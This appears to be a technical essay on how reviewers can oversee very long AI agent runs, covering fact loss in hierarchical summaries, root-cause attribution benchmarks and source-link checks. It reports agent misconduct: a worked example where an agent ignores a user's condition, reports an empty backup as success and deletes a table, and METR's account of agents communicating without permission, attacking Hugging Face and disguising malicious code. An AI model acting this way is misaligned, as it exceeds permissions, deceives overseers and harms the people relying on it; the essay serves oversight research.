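In a later trial, six of the participants used Atlas for about a week in their own work. One of them had gathered from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

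## How omissions accumulate from level to level

The misleading chat summary in the Atlas trial was only one step away from the agent's own record. In a tree of summaries, a fact must pass through several such steps to reach the reviewer, and anything left out at one level is missing from every level above it.

### A simple survival model

Suppose every level keeps a relevant fact with the same probability r, the retention rate, and that each fact's fate at each level is independent of everything else. A fact then survives k levels with probability

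rᵏ,

and an error that a reader can recognize only from m facts together survives with probability

rᵐᵏ.

The migration's tree has three levels: 12 chunk summaries, three group summaries and the final report. If each level keeps 90% of the relevant facts (r = 0.9), a given fact reaches the report with probability 0.9³ = 0.73. The reviewer needs three facts to see the error (the user's condition, the empty backup and the deletion), and all three reach the report with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.39, so the reviewer would miss the error more often than not. To get all three facts into the report nine times out of ten, r would have to be almost 0.99.

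The last call may do better than the formula suggests, because it only needs the three facts to be in its input. All three reach it with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and a model that recognizes the violation will probably report them all.

| Levels | Example | One fact survives | Three facts survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The migration, all 12 summaries merged at once | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | The migration, merged in groups of four | 0.73 | 0.39 |
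| 8 | A run of 1 billion tokens, merged in groups of four | 0.43 | 0.08 |

If the 98% completeness that Anthropic's team found for first-level summaries held at every level, the figures for three levels would rise to 0.94 and 0.83.

### Facts that disappear every time

In practice, some facts are much more likely to survive than others. A deletion stands out at every level, while an empty file that was reported as a success may look unimportant each time. The next table keeps the average survival rate at 0.9 per level but varies it across the three facts.

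| Deletion | Condition | Empty backup | Average survival after three levels | All three survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

More uneven rates make the average look better while lowering the chance of getting all three. If the summarizer always drops details that look routine, the report will never mention that the backup was empty, however high the average is.

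Models seem to drop the same things repeatedly. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize research texts and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, five times at each length. The five versions agreed closely on which claims to include, at about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Content also disappeared in a fairly stable order as the summaries got shorter. Summaries of clinical trial abstracts kept the study's topic even at 10 words, but mostly left out statistical significance below 100 words. Running the same summarizer again is therefore unlikely to recover a missing fact. Asking a model what it prioritizes doesn't help much either, because the models' answers didn't match what they kept. The models are old, and none of the texts were agent logs.

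*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that summaries tend to keep prominent, coherent material, while later questions are often about exact values, negations, units and times. In the migration, the details at risk include an exact value, "zero bytes", and a negation, "nobody checked".

### Does the rate stay constant?

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. A model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarized the summary. The figures are averages over five runs, and the last column assumes the rate from the first round stays the same.

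| Round | Total compression | Decisions intact | Kept in this round | Constant rate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 68% | 83% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 74% | 75% |

After the first round, no decisions were missing, but 9% were incomplete. A developer who tested only that round would have expected three-quarters of the decisions to remain complete after all three, but fewer than half did. Total compression also more than tripled, so the test can't separate the effect of extra rounds from that of a tighter length limit.

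Repeated editing produced the opposite pattern. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for 20 edits. The edits came in pairs, and the second edit in each pair undid the first. A perfect model would therefore return the original document and score 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | Constant rate predicts after 20 | Measured after 20 |
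|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

Here the damage slowed down, as one would expect if fragile details are lost first and the remaining ones are sturdier. The same edits were also repeated, which may have contributed. This evidence comes from editing rather than summarizing, and newer models may do less damage. Still, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits and 16 points apart after 20, so early losses may not predict later ones. Developers should therefore plant known facts of each kind in a test run and look for them in the final report, instead of measuring the loss at one level and multiplying to estimate the total.

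### The length budget

Some omissions are unavoidable because the report is short. These are the cuts at each level of the migration, with chunk and group summaries of 500 tokens and a report of 800:

| Level | Tokens in | Tokens out | Compression | Tokens left per step of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk summary | 150,000 | 500 | 300 times | 6.7 |
| Group summary | 2,000 | 500 | 4 times | 1.7 |
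| Final report | 1,500 | 800 | 1.9 times | 0.9 |

Because the first level makes by far the largest cut, a single r for all levels is too generous to it.

A fixed limit on report length becomes tighter as runs get longer. Suppose each chunk contains one important finding, and each finding takes 25 tokens with its source link, so the report has room for 32 findings.

| Run | Findings | Share that fits | Pages needed for all |
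|---|---|---|---|
| The migration | 12 | 100% | Less than 1 |
| The AI research run, 13 million tokens | 87 | 37% | 5 |
| A run of 1 billion tokens | 6,667 | 0.5% | 417 |

A better model can choose the 32 findings better, but it can't fit more findings into the same space. The obvious solution for the research run is a five-page report. For the billion-token run, the pipeline has to rank or group its findings, and the report should state how many it omits.

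Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, put the limit in terms of information. Let H be the number of bits in the answer to a question, B the number of bits in the summary and A the number of possible answers. The probability of a wrong answer is then at least

(H − B − 1) / log₂ A.

Suppose an agent writes 64 backup files and each has an even chance of being empty. Recording which ones are empty takes 64 bits. If the summary holds 31 bits, a reader who tries to reconstruct the list from it will be wrong at least (64 − 31 − 1)/64 = 50% of the time. Real logs are more predictable and compress better, but a summarizer that isn't given the question still has to divide its bits among everything someone might ask. This is a good reason to include the reviewer's questions in the prompt for every chunk.

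Zahn and Chana tested something close to this worst case, using lists of unrelated drug measurements. Claude Opus did best of the four models. A reader could answer 80% of questions from its summaries at half the original length, 45% at a fifth, 15% at a tenth and 5% at a twentieth. Copying as many facts as fit would have kept 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the facts at those lengths. The other three models did worse than copying at half length, with 25%, 10% and 0% of questions answerable.

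The wording of a length limit also matters, because "brief" leaves the length up to the model. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the same request for a brief description of a news article produced an average of 87 words from GPT-4.1 and 146 from Gemini 3. A strict word limit makes the length more predictable but can cause the model to omit figures without warning, as happened in the task of adding up numbers from files.

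### Omissions, lost qualifications and inventions

A summary can go wrong in three ways, and they aren't equally easy to detect.

| Fault | Example from the migration | What a comparison with the log finds |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The agent ran the backup command at step 395." | Nothing false |
| Lost qualification | "The user allowed the agent to delete the old table." | A true statement without its condition |
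| Invention | "The agent checked the backup before the deletion." | No step that supports it |

The best evidence on how often omissions occur comes from compaction. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied two mid-sized open models on coding and web research tasks and attributed roughly 90% of the failures after compaction to omissions. In one case, the agent was checking three candidate answers. The summary left out the correct one, and the agent never returned to it.

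Lost qualifications can be worse than omissions because they change what an instruction permits. In another of these cases, a user wanted the agent to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in a second. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke. *KV-LTM* (2026) repeats an example of the reverse from another preprint, in which a running summary keeps the instruction "use type hints" but drops the word "everywhere". In that preprint's test, summaries preserved 14% of planted facts exactly, while records tied to quotations preserved 93%.

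Repeated rewriting can also replace facts while leaving the text fluent. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. When it was translated through Thai, the figure 50,000 stayed in the text through every round but no longer referred to the car's value. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 the money went to a small car.

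The damage depended heavily on the settings. When French was the intermediate language, the share of facts that matched the original fell by only about 0.4 percentage points per round for the better model. At a temperature near zero, where a model's output is almost repeatable, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed steady. Stricter prompts also helped. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and translation has no length limit, so the rates are weak evidence about current summarizers. But a low temperature and an explicit instruction to preserve conditions and values are very easy to add.

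In a tree, omissions accumulate with the number of levels, but the risk of added false statements grows with the number of calls. If each call has a 1% chance of adding a false statement, the migration's 16 calls have a 15% chance of adding at least one. For the research run, with almost 120 calls, the chance is 69%. A later level may drop the false statement, but the summaries alone can't show that it is false.

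### Bringing source text into the merges

Ou and Lapata, in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to keep merging from amplifying invented details by giving the model passages from the original document. The passages came from a trained extractor that picked important sentences, a search for text similar to each summary, or the model's own citations as it wrote. The next merge used these passages either alongside the summaries or in place of them. They tested this on 151 sets of court documents averaging 156,000 tokens and 194 books averaging 133,000, using chunks of 8,000 tokens.

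The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on two measures. The first compares the summary with the source, and the second compares the summary's facts with those in an expert's summary.

| What the merging call reads | Source, court | Source, books | Expert, court | Expert, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 76.3 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 79.0 | 58.5 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
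| Extracted sentences only | 79.9 | 59.7 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 83.9 | 57.0 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Cited passages only | 85.8 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 21.8 |

For the books, replacing summaries with cited passages gave the best score when the output was checked against the source, but the worst when it was compared with the experts. The output stayed close to the original but filled its space with dialogue and scenery and left out major events. A check against the source can't penalize these omissions because they don't contradict it.

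Adding extracted sentences to the summaries worked best overall, and adding passages found by search did about as well. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With extracts added, 72.7% were correct, compared with 59.1% for plain merging and 48.8% for extracts alone. Because they checked only one book, a handful of claims could account for the gap between 72.7% and 59.1%. They also didn't track invented claims from level to level, so their results are better evidence that these additions help than that merging amplifies inventions.

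In the migration, passages as long as the summaries would add about 7,500 tokens to the merges, less than half a percent of the run. A search for text about the backup could well return the tool result from step 395, including the line about zero bytes. But the search couldn't find the user's condition if no summary mentioned it.

### Errors that surface within three steps

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the *Slipstream* study as finding that 88% to 100% of compaction errors appear within three steps. In that study, Chen, Pan and colleagues let the agent continue with its full context while another call wrote the summary, so they had a record of what the agent would have done without the summary. On coding tasks, 60% of the first visible deviations came at the first step after compaction, 88% by the third and 96% by the sixth. On web research, 97% came at the first step and all of them by the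 second.

These percentages are less reassuring for reports because they cover only errors that visibly changed the agent's behaviour. An agent that has lost a fact may need it at the next step, but a reviewer reading an incomplete report has no next step that would reveal the omission. The facts that matter can also be much further apart than the two to four steps in the study's comparison, as the user's condition and the deletion are.

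Comparing summaries with later steps is still useful. *Slipstream* has a model check each summary against the agent's next steps before the agent adopts it, which raised success rates by up to 8.8 percentage points. For a finished run, all the later steps are available for this check. A pipeline that already attaches earlier summaries to each chunk, as DocETL's gather operation can, could also check for facts that the chunk depends on but those summaries omit.

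### What the remedies cost

Removing a level helps only if the remaining ones don't become much worse. If one call merges all 12 of the migration's summaries, the three facts survive with probability 0.53 instead of 0.39 at the same r. But r will probably fall, because that call has to compress its input by a factor of 7.5, compared with factors of 4 and 1.9 in the two separate merges. The reviewer also loses the group summaries as intermediate reading. A small test by Colaco and Lahjouji gives some support for fewer rewrites. A model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly overwrote its notes on 12 facts. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them at the end, and did worst when it rewrote most often.

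Larger chunks reduce the number of levels in long runs. With chunks of 900,000 tokens instead of 150,000, the research run needs 15 chunk summaries instead of 87. Merging four at a time then takes the run to three levels instead of five. At r = 0.9, the chance that three facts all survive rises from 0.21 to 0.39. However, the summaries would have to grow from 500 to 3,000 tokens to keep the same compression, and context rot could easily cancel out the gain.

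Protected fields avoid the problem for selected facts. Someone has to choose in advance which facts to protect, but once the pipeline has recorded them, code copies them unchanged past every level, so their retention rate is 1. If the condition and the deletion are protected, only the empty backup has to survive the summaries, and the chance of keeping all three rises to 0.73. Zahn and Chana stored facts this way, as records with a subject, a property, a value and an origin, and all of them survived. Extraction cost 36 cents per 1,000 facts, but the search missed the right record for a fifth of the questions with unusual wording. *ConCise* (2026), a system for answering questions in several rounds of search, adds each round's conclusions to a list and never rewrites them, so early conclusions don't decay, but the list grows with every round. A billion-token run with one 25-token entry per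 chunk would carry 167,000 tokens of protected text.

The easiest remedy is to state in each summary what it leaves out. Code can write most of this statement, for example "75 steps, 14 described, 9 file changes not described". At 20 tokens per chunk, the statements total 240 tokens in the migration, almost a third of the report if it includes them all in full. A model can add the topics it skipped, but its account may be unreliable. Colaco and Lahjouji propose testing such accounts by having the system predict which facts it has kept and then asking about those facts.

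Zahn and Chana's results suggest why such statements matter. When they asked a model 20 direct questions about facts from a heavily shortened list, it replied to 12 that it didn't have the information and got none wrong. But when a model carried on working after losing a project decision, it used the usual default without mentioning any doubt. A reviewer who sees a deletion and no condition is in a similar position, because nothing shows that a condition is missing. If the entry for chunk 2 includes "one user instruction not described", the reviewer has a reason to open step 110.

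## Using summaries to find the original steps

In most of the designs so far, the final call works from summaries. A pipeline can instead use summaries only to locate evidence. A first pass reads the whole trajectory and lists the steps that may matter, code fetches the original text of those steps, and the final call judges the run from that text.

This makes a summary's wording less important, although the summary still has to mention the relevant step. Even if the summary of chunk 6 states that the agent backed up the database at step 395, the final call uses that sentence only as a pointer and reads the tool result itself, including the line about zero bytes.

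### From segment summaries to a root-cause step

Zhang, Feng and colleagues, who built LongRCA Bench, also built a pipeline of this kind, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA). It looks for the root-cause step of a failed run and for the agent responsible. A run with m segments normally takes m + 2 model calls:

1. Code cuts the log into segments of at most 80 steps and about 32,000 characters, preferably where a task ends or one agent hands over to another. Each segment comes with up to five steps from the one before.
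2. One call per segment summarizes it and proposes steps that may have to do with the failure. Code checks that the step numbers exist.
3. One call turns the summaries into an outline of the run, grouping neighbouring segments that serve the same subgoal and noting conflicts between them.
4. Code pools the proposed steps, keeps at most 80 and retrieves their original text. Steps where the failure may have become visible take priority, followed by possible causes.
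5. Code adds earlier instructions. For a step by an agent that carries out or checks work, it looks for the latest instruction addressed to that agent. For other steps, it takes the latest instruction to anyone.
6. The final call reads the original steps and instructions, with the summaries and outline as background. It decides whether the error was already in an instruction or arose when an agent carried it out, and names a step and an agent.

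Code then checks that the step and the agent appear in the log and that any quoted instruction matches the original. If any check fails, the model gets one more try.

The added instructions are meant to keep the model from blaming an agent that faithfully carried out a bad order. In one software run, the instruction at step 27 called for a new parser but didn't mention connecting it to the function that needed it. RCTA identified step 27 with each of four models, while none of the five competing methods identified it with any of the models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

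### Results on LongRCA Bench

The benchmark has 1,140 failed runs from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer service and web tasks, with travel planning making up 60% of the runs. The runs average 156 steps, and the root-cause step comes a median of 48 steps before the end. The average log has about 182,000 characters, or between 50,000 and 105,000 tokens depending on how many characters each token covers. Most of the runs would therefore fit in one call to a current model, so a pipeline that beats a single call here has some advantage other than making the log fit.

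The best of the five competing methods was ECHO, developed at Amazon Web Services and presented in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025). ECHO also mixes original text with condensed text, but it decides how much of each step to keep by its distance from the step under examination. It keeps the full text of the steps directly before and after, the key reasoning from steps two or three away, short outcomes from steps four to six away, and only milestones from the rest of the run. It extracts this material with simple text patterns. ECHO then uses three model calls to judge the run separately, each with different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to concentrate on details. It combines their judgements by a vote, weighting each in proportion to its stated confidence.

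On the short runs of Who&When, ECHO with Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the exact step about 27% of the time. It used about 54,000 tokens per Magentic-One run, three times as many as reading the whole log at once. In the migration, though, distance is a poor guide to which steps matter. When ECHO examines the deletion at step 640, it keeps only milestones from the distant parts of the run, which include both the user's condition and the empty backup.

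These are the percentages of correct answers on LongRCA Bench, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Method | Exact step | Within five steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 7.6 | 19.9 | 26.2 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 37.4 | 51.1 |

RCTA found nearly twice as many root-cause steps as ECHO but still missed three out of four. Always blaming the agent most often at fault in a given type of task would identify the right agent 40.3% of the time, which is better than every method except RCTA.

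RCTA's lead was largest on long runs. In the group with 221 to 728 steps, RCTA found 23.6% of the root-cause steps, ECHO 6.1% and a single reading 1.9%. In the shortest group, with up to 63 steps, the figures were 34.8%, 27.9% and 21.4%. The groups contain different mixes of tasks, so length may not fully explain the difference.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also compared five models on a fixed sample of 200 runs. The table gives the percentage of exact steps.

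| Model | Whole log at once | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5 | 13.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

Replacing the cheap DeepSeek model with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the score for a single reading but added only three points to RCTA's. The study didn't give the methods equal budgets, so some of RCTA's lead may come from using more computation. The methods also found different root-cause steps. With each of the first four models in the table, RCTA located 23 to 35 that all five competitors missed, while the competitors together located 27 to 40 that RCTA missed.

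### Retrieving the right step without choosing it

To find where RCTA loses the root-cause step, Zhang, Feng and colleagues tracked that step through the pipeline on the same 200 runs. As a control, they replaced the retrieved steps with the same number of evenly spaced steps and removed the accompanying hints. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Where the root-cause step appears | RCTA | Evenly spaced steps |
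|---|---|---|
| Among the retrieved steps | 51.0 | 19.5 |
| Among those or the added instructions | 63.0 | 37.5 |
| In the evidence for the final answer | 38.5 | 25.5 |
| As the final answer | 28.0 | 22.0 |

The final call was given the right step in 63% of runs but selected it in only 28% of all runs. The product r × s from rule-based flagging applies here. If every correct answer came from a run in which the step was available, r is 0.63 and s is 28/63, or 0.44. Perfect retrieval with the same final call would then reach 44% accuracy, and a perfect final call with the same retrieval would reach 63%. The control also suggests that improving only the search has a limited effect. RCTA's retrieval made the right step available in 25.5 percentage points more of the runs, but accuracy rose by only six points.

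Removing parts of RCTA gives less certain results. Exact-step accuracy fell from 28.0% to 22.0% in the control above, to 24.5% without the added instructions, to 25.0% without the prompt to reason backwards from instruction to action, and to 26.5% without the final validation. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. The parts may still help, because a sample of 200 runs can reliably detect only differences of about nine or ten points.

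The added instructions seem to help when the root cause of a failure is an instruction from one agent to another. In 41 such runs, RCTA found the root cause 51.2% of the time with the added instructions and 24.4% without them. In 39 runs that contained such instructions but failed for another reason, adding them made no difference. Both groups are small, and the researchers examined them after the main test.

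RCTA is also unstable. In three runs on 30 trajectories, any two runs identified the same step only 50% to 57% of the time. A reviewer should treat a single step number from such a pipeline as a place to start reading.

### People disagree about the step too

Twenty-two graduate students labelled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. For 294 runs, at least two students worked independently, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The two labels were for the same step in 40.3% of pairs, within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Agreement on the responsible agent was higher, at 66.1%.

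Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team removed 60 of the original 1,200 runs, including those that stayed ambiguous. The final labels should therefore be better than any one student's, but it would still be unfair to compare RCTA's 24.1% with a perfect 100%. RCTA's first place doesn't depend on whose label is used. The researchers rescored the 294 runs 10,000 times, picking one of the students' labels at random for each run, and RCTA came first every time.

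Careful people can disagree about which step was the root cause of the migration failure. The root-cause step is the earliest one that introduces the decisive error that is never repaired. Step 395 qualifies if that error is the empty backup, which nobody repaired. Step 640 qualifies if it is the deletion, because until then the agent could have run the backup again. These steps are 245 apart, and a reviewer needs both. A report that lists each suspect step with its part in the failure is more useful than one that names only one step.

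### Letting the model search the raw log

RCTA reads the whole log once and then returns to selected steps. Other systems skip this first pass and give the model tools to search the original log and open the parts it selects.

The method Continual Search (Raj et al., September 2026) produced the second-pass results reported earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.8 improved when told to look for evidence it hadn't read. The model gives a diagnosis, then gets three more turns in the same session, each with a prompt to challenge that diagnosis and open something new. In the 50 long runs, the record included configuration files, system logs and test results as well as the trajectory. Opus 4.8 had opened 70.5% of these materials on average after its first turn and 98.5% after its fourth. When the prompt asked it only to reconsider, it had opened only 75.6% by the end.

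In one case, the extra files changed the judging model's verdict. A user had asked an agent to schedule an event, email a friend about it and respond to the friend's answer. From the trajectory, the model concluded that the agent had given up after waiting about three seconds. In its third turn, it opened the configuration file and the console log for the first time, which showed that the three seconds represented three minutes of simulated time. The agent had waited as long as it should, but the test environment had delivered nothing, so the model attributed the failure to the environment instead.

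The gains shrink as logs grow. Raj and colleagues divided the runs into thirds by size. In the largest third, where the median record was 3.4 megabytes (roughly 900,000 tokens, half the length of the migration), the four-turn diagnosis scored no better than the first one. Each third has only about 17 runs, and on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 shorter runs, the method stayed ahead even in the largest third. But accuracy fell with size in both sets of runs.

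Raj and colleagues report these average costs and scores per run on TRAIL, where the median record is 100,000 tokens:

| Method | F1, Opus 4.8 | Cost | F1, GPT-5.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 0.482 | $1.59 | 0.429 | $2.22 |
| Majority of four separate diagnoses | 0.430 | $6.52 | 0.383 | $8.65 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 | 0.494 | $5.83 |

Starting the diagnosis afresh four times cost more than four connected turns and did worse than a single diagnosis. A cheaper model can also be enough. With Continual Search at default settings, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 on TRAIL and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498. Sonnet's runs cost about 64% as much as Fable's.

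*SAFARI* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also combines reading and searching tools, but adds a short-term memory that carries notes from one turn to the next. It beat the best earlier results on Who&When by 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, and on part of TRAIL by 19% with only 25,000. When the fault lay five times beyond the model's context window, its precision was still 0.58, meaning that 58% of the faults it named were correct. Precision doesn't count the faults a system misses, which are the ones a reviewer should worry about most.

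*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) goes furthest in keeping the log out of the context window. A recursive language model (RLM) starts with little more than the length of the text and its first few lines. The full text is stored in a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to search the text, split it and call a model on the pieces, and it stores the answers in other variables. Only a short extract of the code's printed output goes back into the context window.

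The researchers tested RLMs on long documents and lists, not on agent logs. One task was to answer questions using 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. Another used a list of only 32,000 tokens, but the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries. All the methods below used GPT-5 except Claude Code, which used Claude Opus 4.1. The compaction agent and the RLMs also used smaller GPT-5 models for part of the work.

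| Method | 1,000 documents | Average cost | Pairs of entries | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction agent | 70.5 | $0.57 | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| Claude Code with the text in a file | 84.0 | $2.03 | 6.5 | $2.99 |
| OpenCode with the text in a file | 94.0 | Not reported | 4.8 | Not reported |
| RLM, one level of calls | 91.3 | $0.99 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| RLM, three levels of calls | 92.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

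An ordinary coding agent with a file did as well as an RLM at finding a few facts in a huge text. This was not true of the pairs task, where a program has to call a model many times in a loop. Checking user instructions against later actions is like the pairs task. In the migration, a program could call a model on each step that changed something, along with all of the user's messages. With 40 such steps of 2,000 tokens and 3,000 tokens of messages in each call, this would take 200,000 tokens, a ninth of the run, and the call for step 640 would include the user's condition.

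The median RLM run cost less than the median direct call to the model, but the average was higher because a few runs kept searching without finding an answer. A pipeline that uses an RLM therefore needs a spending limit.

All three approaches save money by leaving parts of the log unread. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab estimate that reading the 1,000 documents once with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, more than the RLM's average cost of finding the answer. On TRAIL, Opus 4.8 had read about 24,000 different tokens by the end of Continual Search, or around a quarter of a typical record. Reading only part of the log is fine when the question has a known target. For an open question, such as whether anything went wrong, a first pass over every chunk is safer because a targeted search can miss unexpected problems.

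### An investigation at full scale

The largest published example of this kind of reading comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In August 2026 it investigated about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had communicated without permission, many of which attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how three people analysed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often with nested trees of sub-agents, look for patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to read. The work took six days and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, though that includes repeated passes and the analysis of over 70,000 messages and files.

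The investigators couldn't check as much as they wanted. Short passages were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding text, and the analysing agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

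That experience suggests retrieving some of the surrounding steps as well, as in rule-based flagging. It also suggests quoting the decisive lines in the final report, so that a reader can judge the agent's behaviour without relying on the model's description of it.

### What source links let a reviewer check

Source links, such as Transect's links to turns, also let human readers go from a summary to the original steps. Readers can use these links for several checks, but each check covers less than it may seem to.

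| Check | What it takes | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| The linked step exists | Code | Step 395 is in the log. |
| The quoted words are in it | Code | The success message is there. |
| The step supports the statement | Reading the step | The zero bytes contradict "backed up". |
| The statement is fair in context | Reading other steps | Step 640 alone looks like a normal clean-up. |
| Nothing important is missing | Starting from the log | No sentence mentions step 110, so no link leads there. |

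RCTA's validation stops at the second check. It accepts a quoted instruction if the words match or largely overlap with the original, which doesn't establish that the instruction contains the error. A person or another model call has to do the third check. That check is the most valuable for the effort because it catches inventions and misreadings and requires opening only one step.

Correct links can't show that a report is complete. If a reviewer opens 20 links and finds 20 accurate statements, what the report includes is probably accurate. But the report could still omit the user's condition, and the reviewer would have no link to reveal the omission. Links may even make matters worse if their accuracy leads the reviewer to trust the whole report.

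Finding omissions requires starting from the record and checking it against the report. Code can list every user message and every step that changed something, then mark those that no statement links to. In the migration, it would mark step 110. METR used a similar check on its own evidence. The investigators sampled messages that the agents had posted and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. With an early set of about 285 transcripts, they found the writer for only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and a more thorough search by OpenAI raised that to 6. Most of the relevant transcripts were evidently missing, which rereading the 285 would not have revealed. OpenAI then supplied the larger set, and a new sample indicated that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

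### The migration with original steps

For the migration, the pipeline can keep its 12 chunks. Each summary call returns five candidate steps, for a total of 60 steps, or 120,000 tokens of original text. With 3,000 tokens of user messages and 6,000 tokens of summaries, the final call reads 129,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token window. This adds about 7% to the number of tokens needed to read the run once.

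The call for chunk 9 will very likely propose step 640. Code adds all the user's messages, so step 110 is included whatever the summaries contain. RCTA's own rule is too narrow here because it adds only the latest earlier instruction. If the user had written about column names at step 500, the rule would add that message instead of the condition at step 110.

Step 395 is less certain to be selected, because the call for chunk 6 may well fill its five places with steps that look more troubling than a successful backup. But once the final call has read the condition alongside the deletion, it has a reason to check the backup, and with a search tool it can look for the backup file's name. The search returns step 395, with its zero bytes, and nothing between steps 395 and 640. It would miss a check under a different filename, so the model should also reread chunks 7 and 8 if the summaries leave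 any doubt.

The report can then state that the user told the agent at step 110 not to delete the old table until someone had checked the backup, that the backup file from step 395 is empty, that the agent deleted the table at step 640, and that a search for the file's name found no check between steps 395 and 640. The reviewer can confirm the first three statements by opening those three steps, about 15 pages in all, and the fourth by rerunning the search.
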